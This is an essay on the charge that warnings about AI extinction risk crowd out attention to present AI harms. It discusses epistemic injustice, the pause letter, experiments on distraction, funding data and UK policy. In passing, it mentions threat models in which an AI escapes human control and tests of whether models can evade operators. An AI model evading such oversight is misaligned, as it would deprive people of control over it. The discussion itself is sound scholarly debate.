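# Replies to the charge that talk of AI extinction risk silences the people AI already harms

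## What the charge of silencing says

Two communities of researchers and campaigners warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly about different things. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms, which are those that deployed AI systems and the AI industry are causing now. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave a typical list in Scientific American: wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, deepfake pornography, routine discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through the software that manages workers. AI safety deals mainly with catastrophic misuse of advanced AI and with loss of human control over it. Its most extreme concern is existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a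 one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories included OpenAI head Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

Many people in AI ethics think that warning about extinction from AI is itself harmful. They say it draws attention and credibility away from the people AI already hurts and the researchers who document that harm, until neither group can get a proper hearing.

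The two labels are stereotypes, and many people fit neither. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared a new statement against AI harms and added that her policy working group believed present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, the signatories included researchers from Google DeepMind as well as Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of extinction talk. Affected groups, the people present harms hurt most, are also distinct from the researchers who speak about them. A man arrested because of a false face match and a professor who publishes on face recognition may both go unheard, but probably for different reasons.

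### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel became public in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not apply to other AI research or existing products. Communications of the ACM reported that the signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but not the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft or Google.

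Much of the letter concerned immediate problems. It raised propaganda and lost jobs before "nonhuman minds" and the loss of control of civilisation. The first entry in its alphabetical list of supporting research was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the risks of large language models.

Those four criticised the letter on 31 March through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that AI's harms are happening now and come from the people and corporations who deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of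 the letter's recommendations and had themselves proposed measures such as watermarks for synthetic media, but they thought the good proposals were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a phrase quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

The complaint so far is about priorities. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also made a point about who was speaking, calling it "a privilege that some of us don't have" to ignore active harms. The institute's funding strengthened her point, since Musk's foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* recalled that Google had pushed out researchers over the paper, so they came to the dispute with some experience of losing a platform.

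### What it means to wrong someone as a knower

Being ignored is common and often fair, so critics who call it an injustice need to explain how not being heard can wrong someone. The standard account comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who defines epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower.

Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her by saying "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He may mean it kindly, but he still wrongs her and loses a true piece of information.

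Credibility excess is the opposite error, giving a speaker more credibility than their evidence or expertise warrants. An accent that suggests an expensive education can cause this error when the listener knows nothing else about the speaker.

Hermeneutical injustice arises before anyone speaks, when shared concepts leave out what a group needs to make sense of its own experience. It can occur without any single hearer being at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives Fricker's example of sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women had trouble explaining to others, or even to themselves, what was happening to them at work.

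Two details of Fricker's account matter for the argument about AI. First, she does not count an honest mistake as testimonial injustice. In her example, a philosopher mistakes a medical ethicist for a medical doctor and so discounts his views on moral theory. The ethicist gets less credibility than he deserves, but nobody has wronged him, because the mistake did not come from prejudice. Second, Fricker denies that a single case of credibility excess is a testimonial injustice, and she also denies that credibility is a good to be shared out like wealth. She holds that hearers owe each speaker whatever belief the evidence supports, and that credibility is not in limited supply. If she is right, believing Hinton too much does not leave less credibility for Gebru.

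Sometimes, though, believing one person means disbelieving another. Fricker's central example is the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jury must take the word of a black man or that of a white girl, and she calls that trial zero-sum. Whether the public argument over AI resembles the trial depends on whether the two communities contradict each other or talk about different things. They mostly talk about different facts, but they often disagree about what should come first. Other philosophers have also criticized Fricker's treatment of credibility excess, effectively so according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

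### The charge as an argument

The critics rarely set their charge out step by step. In its strongest form it would run like this:

1. Attention, money and credibility flow to those who warn of extinction (the attention premise).
2. As a result, the public and policymakers hear less from affected groups and from those who document their harms (the hearing premise).
3. The difference reflects the speakers' social position, not the quality of their evidence (the position premise).
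4. So society wrongs these people as knowers (the injustice premise, which is really the conclusion).

The hearing premise includes the distraction hypothesis, an empirical claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. If this hypothesis is true and the position premise is false, society may be directing its attention badly, but it has not committed an epistemic injustice.

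This is a reconstruction, and four published critiques support different parts of it. The premise about attention has the broadest support. *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale's entry in the AI Now Institute's lexicon of alternative AI concepts, argues that institutions in rich countries set the research agenda on existential risk and so decide which problems get a share of limited funding. Singh and Vale borrow an explanation from the researcher Karin Kuhlemann, who calls catastrophes "sexy" if they are easy to picture, sudden, and neatly matched to an academic field, as a rogue superintelligence is and electronic waste is not.

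Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also give the clearest argument for the hearing premise: politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention to one future takes it away from other issues. They do not measure this loss. Singh and Vale likewise assert, without testing it, that distant apocalypses distract from present hazards. Researchers have since tried to test this claim, and their results bear directly on the replies.

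Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for the position premise in *AI and the falling sky*, a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They see a conflict of interest when technology leaders who profit from AI also lead the public debate about its ethics. They also discuss effective altruism, a movement that tries to use the best evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermism, an allied view that makes influencing the far future a key moral priority. Both have done much to spread concern about x-risk. The paper quotes a magazine's description of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree, living in North America or Europe. Jecker and colleagues argue that people so alike may hear their own views echoed until those views seem natural.

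They cite a 2019 survey of 84 AI ethics guidance documents, in which the United States and Britain supplied more than a third and no African or South American country appeared. They also cite a finding that authors with industry ties had overtaken academics in the literature on AI ethics. Both figures describe who writes about AI ethics in general. They are good evidence that the conversation is narrow, but the narrowness is not limited to people who warn of extinction.

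The position premise also holds that the warnings have not earned their credibility by evidence. Bareis and colleagues, who contribute most to this part of the argument, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims that relied on loose definitions of intelligence, and hardly any attention to chips, investment or politics. They argue that calculated dates and probabilities make the claims seem precise and turn "authors" into "experts". In Fricker's terms this would be credibility excess, though Bareis and colleagues do not use the concept or argue from epistemic injustice.

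They also remark that critical voices seem to publish outside the two large databases they searched. Their sample can support only part of that. They included only papers mainly about existential risk, so a study of biased hiring software would never have qualified, and its absence is not evidence either way on whether its authors struggle to get published. The search dates from September 2024, so it leaves out everything written since. The position premise remains the most contested of the four. A November 2026 study of race in safety research and remarks by Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark are part of that dispute.

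The remaining part of the charge is the claim of injustice. Jecker and colleagues come closest to using the whole argument. They define epistemic justice as a requirement to be fair and inclusive in producing knowledge and assigning credibility. They apply it to longtermism, arguing that anyone who offers an ethic for all humanity must consider moral traditions from outside the West, including African ones that put community and solidarity first. They are demanding inclusion more than showing that particular speakers met with prejudice. They also ask for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

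Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, state that people suffer hermeneutical injustice, but they trace it mainly to causes other than talk of extinction risk. Poorer countries import rules that the European Union, the United States or China wrote for themselves. Their citizens also use AI systems that misread local languages and do not recognise indigenous concepts. Gwagwa and Mollema criticise both fear of extinction and concern with immediate harm as rooted in Western societies and worries. They ask the United Nations to prioritise risks by their probability and consequences rather than by who fears them. This supports the position premise, but the criticism also applies to AI ethics, since a Western researcher who speaks about affected groups can crowd them out too.

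### Three things "silencing" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using "silencing" for separate complaints. One is that people are crowded out, meaning that nobody doubts what they say but there is no room for it on the front page or in the budget. Singh and Vale describe this when they write about limited funding, as do Bareis and colleagues when they write about limited attention. Crowding out can happen without any prejudice. To show it, a critic needs counts of coverage, grants and laws from before and after warnings of extinction became prominent.

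Marge Sherwood is disbelieved, meaning that people hear her but discount what she says because of who she is. The four critiques offer surprisingly little evidence of this kind of disbelief. Jecker and colleagues even report a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists in which 58 per cent said AI tools in research can entrench bias or discrimination in data. Those scientists believe in at least one of the harms that AI ethics researchers describe, although the poll did not measure whose testimony about it they would trust. A proper test would compare how people treat equally good evidence from speakers of different social standing.

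People can also be heard, and even believed, and still have no part in defining the problem, because others have already decided what counts as a catastrophe and treat their experience as less important. More coverage of present harms would not resolve this complaint if the same people kept making that decision. This is the main concern of Gwagwa and Mollema, and also of Singh and Vale, who devote much of their essay to reclaiming the word "existential". They apply it to autonomous weapons in Libya and to call-centre workers in the Philippines who stand to lose their livelihoods to chatbots. They also draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts as an existential catastrophe a "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way. They argue that this description should fit a world that escaped rogue superintelligence by accepting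 ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations.

The replies differ in which premise, if any, they deny. Advocates who say that concern about extinction does not reduce concern about present harms reject the distraction hypothesis, and so deny the hearing premise. The shared-cause argument is another objection to that premise. If both kinds of harm arise from opaque systems and unaccountable companies, and call for many of the same remedies, then attention to one can help address the other. Those who reply that the charge misjudges who deserves belief deny the position premise. They can also use Fricker's own view of credibility excess to dispute the conclusion that anyone has been wronged as a knower. People who practise bridging, which means deliberately connecting the two communities, need not deny any premise. They can accept that affected groups go unheard and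 try to change that.

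## The reply that present harms and catastrophic risks go together

Seven months before the pause letter, Piper (2022) argued in the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* that AI ethics and AI safety researchers were describing the same mistake, giving power to opaque systems that nobody can audit. One of her examples is software that gives women lower credit limits than equally qualified men. She thinks the two groups feud because public attention is scarce and each fears losing it to the other.

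This version of the shared-cause argument is about a property of the technology. Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from work on solar geoengineering, offered a more political version in 2023. He blames both kinds of harm on a few companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, that can make decisions affecting much of humanity with no outside check. He thinks it hardly matters whether their systems are crude text predictors or close to superintelligence. If the systems are crude, the promise of superhuman AI excuses the harm they do and brings their makers more power. If they are nearly superintelligent, their makers are risking everyone's lives. He therefore argues that people who disagree about the harms should oppose the companies together, using competition law, liability for harmful outputs, copyright suits and limits on computing power to slow or stop the research.

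Either version can apply without the other. A government department that runs a welfare algorithm nobody understands has the problem Piper describes, even if no AI company was involved. Futerman would still object to OpenAI even if its models were perfectly transparent.

Both treat present harms and catastrophe as two effects of one cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms can also lead to catastrophe. The familiar kind of existential risk is "decisive", in which a superintelligent system escapes control and destroys humanity in one abrupt event. An "accumulative" risk builds up from smaller disruptions, each survivable, that weaken institutions until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Much of this weakening comes from feedback loops. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with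 more surveillance, weakening democracy further each time.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and smart fridges and mirrors give criminals a way into people's homes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and old disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

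One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence for permanent collapse, since most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh does not estimate a probability and calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

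The accumulative argument also gives more reason to help some victims than others. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social or ethical risk has existential implications, and the scenario includes only harms that could spread through a whole system. A wrongful arrest over a false face match may never spread, so anyone who cared about present harms only because they could contribute to a later catastrophe would have little reason to care about that arrest.

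### A small credit-scoring model

One example shows how far a shared cause leads to shared remedies. Suppose a bank sets credit limits with a model trained on its past loans and, as in Piper's article, the model gives women lower limits than men. Neither the applicants nor the bank's staff can find out why. The model is small enough to run on an office computer.

Piper's version of the argument fits this case well. Rules requiring the bank to explain its decisions and admit outside auditors would help the applicants. Similar rules would help anyone trying to check a frontier model, one of the most capable systems. So would progress in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, which Kasirzadeh cites as a method already carried over from work on social risks to work on existential ones.

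The overlap is smaller in what auditors actually test. Auditors at the bank compare the credit limits of men and women with similar finances, while those at a frontier laboratory test whether a model can evade its operators' control or help someone make a weapon. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) concede a similar trade-off, in that removing bias and toxicity from training data may be a priority for present harms yet do nothing about existential risk.

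Futerman's version has more trouble with this case. If every AI company stopped training frontier models tomorrow, the bank's model would keep running and women would keep getting lower limits. The model also uses far too little computing power to fall under a cap on computing. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, he argued that smaller, specialised models could prove equally or more disruptive, as Swoboda and colleagues report. He was also worried about burdening the state's AI companies, but a law that covers only the largest models would still miss the bank's. Liability could cover the bank if lawmakers extended it beyond the generative AI that Futerman had in mind.

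Kasirzadeh's proposals allow for this gap. They combine central control for decisive risks, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with many bodies for accumulative risks that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A banking regulator might well find the credit model, which an international inspectorate for advanced AI would have no reason to look for.

One of Futerman's readers objected that if the risk of extinction is negligible, the fact that the companies do some harm is a poor reason to oppose them altogether, just as harming wildlife does not by itself make wind farms bad overall. The reader added that a worry about AI in nuclear command suggests a much more targeted remedy. Futerman answered that he was writing for people who already think the present course too dangerous, whatever their reasons. This is a fair answer, but it means his argument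 can help those people act together without giving anyone else a reason to join them.

People who agree that present harms and catastrophic risks go together may still want incompatible remedies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that remedies for concentrated power can make loss of control more likely, and vice versa. For instance, releasing powerful models to everyone would stop a few firms from monopolising them, but nobody could then recall them. Central control would instead concentrate power. This complicates Futerman's view that every harm comes from concentrated power. But Mowshowitz expects most remedies for either everyday harms or existential risk to be neutral or helpful for the other. The exceptions he gives are competition for limited budgets and some short-term fixes that would not work on stronger systems.

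### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

Problems with a common cause can still compete. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and the charities for each compete for donors. The distraction hypothesis could therefore be true even if Piper and Futerman are right about everything else, and critics continue to assert it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis primarily an "ideological distraction". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers have limited resources, so the more urgent harms should come first.

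Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, break the hypothesis into four effects. On their reconstruction, the hypothesis is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debate, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

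Talk of extinction risk is a poor explanation for several of the effects attributed to it. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, for example if companies talked abstractly about future systems while belittling current harms.

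Their analysis shows how many links the critics would have to prove, but not that the links are missing, because it offers a plausible alternative explanation rather than a measurement. They rely heavily on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, for measurements.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence on public opinion. It reports three online experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, that were run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first and third experiments used Americans, and half the participants in the second were British. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten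 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Participants in the third answered all of these questions.

As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms, though the third experiment found no reliable increase after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms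 more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger and tested the same effect, the headlines raised the perceived impact by 0.11 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (adjusted P = 0.67). The earlier fall was probably due to chance, though one failed replication cannot rule out a small effect. Mowshowitz was wrong to read the results as showing that extinction warnings clearly increase concern about immediate harms.

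Ratings could also miss a distraction effect, because a participant can give every problem nine out of ten, while an editor or a minister has to choose between them. The experiments could miss one, too, because the control group had also lived through the extinction headlines of 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, sensibly counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

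Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong to fear that talk of extinction risk would distract from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy separately, and thought the fear had come true in neither case. His main example was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Since then, he said, the two communities had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

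### Grants, searches and government policy

The same order was central to Grunewald's 2023 analysis. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, present harms it should have neglected if concern about extinction had crowded out everything else that year. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", though she had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention.

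Grunewald also looked at funding. The Ford Foundation gave the League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. DAIR, Gebru's institute, got $1 million over three years and then $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. The results for Google searches were more mixed. In Grunewald's statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most other topics showed no clear effect.

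He acknowledged that each strand of evidence was weak and that the causal model was certainly wrong, because it left out other things that might drive both kinds of search. He also warned that foundations take months to change course, so the grants could rule out only the worst and most immediate outcomes. He did not compare these grants with funding for AI safety. If safety funding grew faster, AI ethics groups could have lost ground even while receiving more money. His figures also don't show whom ministers and officials consulted, which may matter most to affected groups.

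Grunewald also doubted a comparison with climate change that Piper and others have used. They usually argue that people who worry about climate tipping points are rarely accused of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. He suspected that this was because hardly any environmentalists care only about present damage, and that those few do complain. In AI, by contrast, many people care about present harms and dismiss the speculative ones. He added that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so perhaps more environmentalists should complain.

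President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms, and the White House told officials in a follow-up order to review everything done under it. In the revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump attacked diversity programmes and "climate extremism". That looks like hostility to anti-discrimination work in general, and it gives no support to the idea that worry about extinction pushed bias off the agenda. The revoked order is still good evidence that one government attended to both kinds of risk in 2023, but both lost their place in policy when it was revoked. Mowshowitz even thinks that concerns about AI ethics have made it harder to discuss extinction, because they have made "safety" a toxic word for the Trump administration.

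Critics have a better case in Britain. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) complain in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that a narrow, technical idea of safety dominated the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's talks on AI. They see a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and documented harms. Their review of 167 papers sorts those harms into 14 categories, which shows that the evidence was plentiful, but they did not measure how much attention the summit gave it. By Grunewald's rough count, three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. He accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but noted the organisers' explanation that existing international and domestic processes were better places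 to deal with bias.

The UK government's AI Safety Institute could have been one of those places. The government's November 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's long-standing priorities. His account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 promise. Either the institute dropped bias in 2025, or bias had never been a priority despite the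 announcement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Loss of control stayed within the renamed institute's remit. In the full statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government warned of risks "from the models themselves" and left bias to a separate departmental scheme on fairness. This is the clearest sign of crowding out in the institutional evidence, but some present harms benefited along with existential risk. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which will study AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and its wider remit includes fraud. The government seems to have favoured harms that threaten national security or involve serious crime over harms such as unfair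 credit limits.

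## The dispute over who deserves to be believed

In May 2023 the *New York Times* ran Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI on its front page. Less than three years earlier his Google colleague Timnit Gebru, one of the few Black women at Google Research, had lost her job after a dispute over the paper on large language models. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that about 6,900 people had signed a petition calling her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". Thalen, in *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, contrasts the praise for Hinton with the harassment that women at Google had faced. Critics take such contrasts as support for the position premise, that who gets a hearing depends more on social position than on evidence.

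Google's treatment of Gebru is weaker evidence that anyone disbelieved her. Google maintained that she had resigned. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, accepted that the paper "surveyed valid concerns" but complained that it ignored too much relevant research. A company can also punish a researcher because it believes her. Hinton was also leaving Google when he spoke out, and ChatGPT had by then made AI front-page news. Prejudice may well have affected how Google treated Gebru, but the two cases differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

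### Where the fear of extinction came from

Kelsey Piper's *A Field Guide to AI Safety*, published in Asterisk, traces the worry to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control. No AI company existed then, so none can have invented the idea to sell its products. Many critics nonetheless suspect a commercial motive. Amnesty International's *Global* (2023) found a "brutal double irony" in the extinction statement, partly because some signatories ran the companies building the technology. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that such warnings can benefit AI companies by drawing investment, attracting recruits and encouraging rules that burden smaller competitors.

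A claim isn't false just because someone has a motive for repeating it. People who sell burglar alarms profit from talking about burglary, but burglaries do happen. However, the fact that Turing raised the worry in 1951 doesn't show that he was right, or explain why it reached heads of government in 2023.

In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced AI safety to a set of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and connected these to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) builds on that history and on research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as a close-knit community with shared methods and overlapping funders. If funders in such a community pay for many good papers on one question and few on another, the public will hear a lopsided selection of sound arguments, even if no one is paid to lie.

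This account plausibly explains how some arguments get heard more than others, but it can't show that existential risk is unreal. The link to eugenics helps the critics' case least because research communities can outgrow objectionable origins, as Bristow and colleagues point out. They add that even the critics who drew the link are unsure how far AI developers endorse these ideologies. The point about funding also applies to AI ethics, where foundations decide which projects get grants.

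### Calling it science fiction

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who sides mostly with AI safety, accuses critics of dismissing the claim of AI existential risk without answering it. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had no part in the Stochastic Parrots paper, who called it "just science fiction" in a 2023 debate. He answers that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920. Bender and Hanna (2026) kept up the habit when they advertised a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, as a discussion of Senator Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

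The philosopher Huw Price thinks such dismissals are reckless as well as rude. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives". He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests taking the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, people would need to be more than 99.99999 per cent sure that AI won't kill everyone before they set the risk aside, and *Nature*'s editors could not have been that sure.

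An obvious objection to setting a low bar for taking risks seriously is that people could block almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities come from the experts whose credibility is in dispute, so they can't settle who deserves to be believed. A low bar also does little to help decide which problems should come first, because harms that are already happening, such as banks' biased credit decisions, would meet any bar.

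Price's main example supports the critics' case at least as well as his own. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the firm that made the space shuttle's seals, warned that they would fail in the cold. Managers overruled him, and the *Challenger* exploded. Price concludes that institutions should expect attacks on people who bring bad news and disregard those attacks unless they bear on credibility. Gebru, who warned her employer about a technology central to its business, resembles Boisjoly more closely than Hinton does.

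Calling a claim science fiction may be an epistemic injustice. In Fricker's standard case the prejudice is against the speaker, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are unlikely victims of that, since both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. But Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, argues that prejudice can also be directed at what someone says. In *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, Lord Henry doesn't believe Dorian's claim that an actress is a genius, because he thinks no woman is one. His prejudice is against women, not against Dorian. Similarly, the white lawyer who defends Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird* is disbelieved because of what he says about black people. An eminent speaker can therefore suffer this kind of injustice, although some philosophers who accept the concept classify it as epistemic but not testimonial injustice.

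Lord Henry's disbelief still rests on contempt for women. Lowe traces most prejudice of this kind to flawed ideologies, distorted ideas about how society should be organised that tend to resist counter-evidence. Scorn for robot stories is not obviously such an ideology. A listener could also reasonably doubt Hinton and Bengio because Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, had not signed the extinction statement when The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported it. Writing about AI in medicine, Hummel argues in *Privilege Under Review* (2026) that a charge of epistemic injustice needs evidence that prejudice caused the disbelief. By that test, dismissing the risk as "science fiction" is usually just a bad argument. Obscure AI safety researchers would be more plausible victims than Hinton. Bristow and colleagues report that some complain of social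 and professional punishment, but a complaint alone would not meet Hummel's test either.

Lowe's concept may help the critics more than it helps Häggström. Joy Buolamwini worked with Gebru on a study of face-analysis software. The software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time and white men 0.8 per cent of the time. Buolamwini told Rolling Stone India that people often asked why she was "focused on Black women", though she had studied men and women of all skin tones. She asked in return why nobody put that question to the many researchers who focused on white men. This is only an anecdote, but her listeners seem to have treated a finding about Black women as a special interest, whoever reported it.

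Häggström finds the arguments against existential risk so weak that he looks for psychological reasons why people accept them. He suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that anyone who sees society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to make sense of a risk that would kill everyone equally. This comes close to what he criticises, because he explains a belief by the believer's politics, much as Gebru and Torres do. His explanation is just as little help in judging whether the belief is true.

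### Whether ranking a harm lower silences anyone

Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but he concluded that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. One example is the *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". From the other side he found little more than an occasional snide remark and comparisons like Hinton's. Häggström is a well-read participant with a declared side, and he relied on his impression rather than a count of confrontational papers, which other researchers have since made.

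Critics often quote what Hinton said in 2023 when a CNN interviewer asked about his silence over Gebru's dismissal. He said her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of AI taking over. Asked later whether he stood by this, he replied in Rolling Stone India that takeover by a superior digital intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", even though the latter "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

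Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres cut those last fourteen words and calls the cut malicious. He offers no evidence of malice, but the words matter because without them Hinton seems to dismiss the problem. Silva and Oduro also leave them out. Restoring them doesn't fully answer the critics. Hinton added the qualification only after a reporter challenged him, and he had said nothing publicly when Google dismissed Gebru. He explained that he had not dealt with her at Google and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about the matter. His more recent warnings have been broader. NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers* reported that at a forum with Sanders at Georgetown University, he spent much of the hour on job losses.

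Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was blunter when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance on Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation* in June 2023. He replied that extinction was not in the very distant future, then said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro, who quote him, omit some words between the two statements, which may have softened the second.

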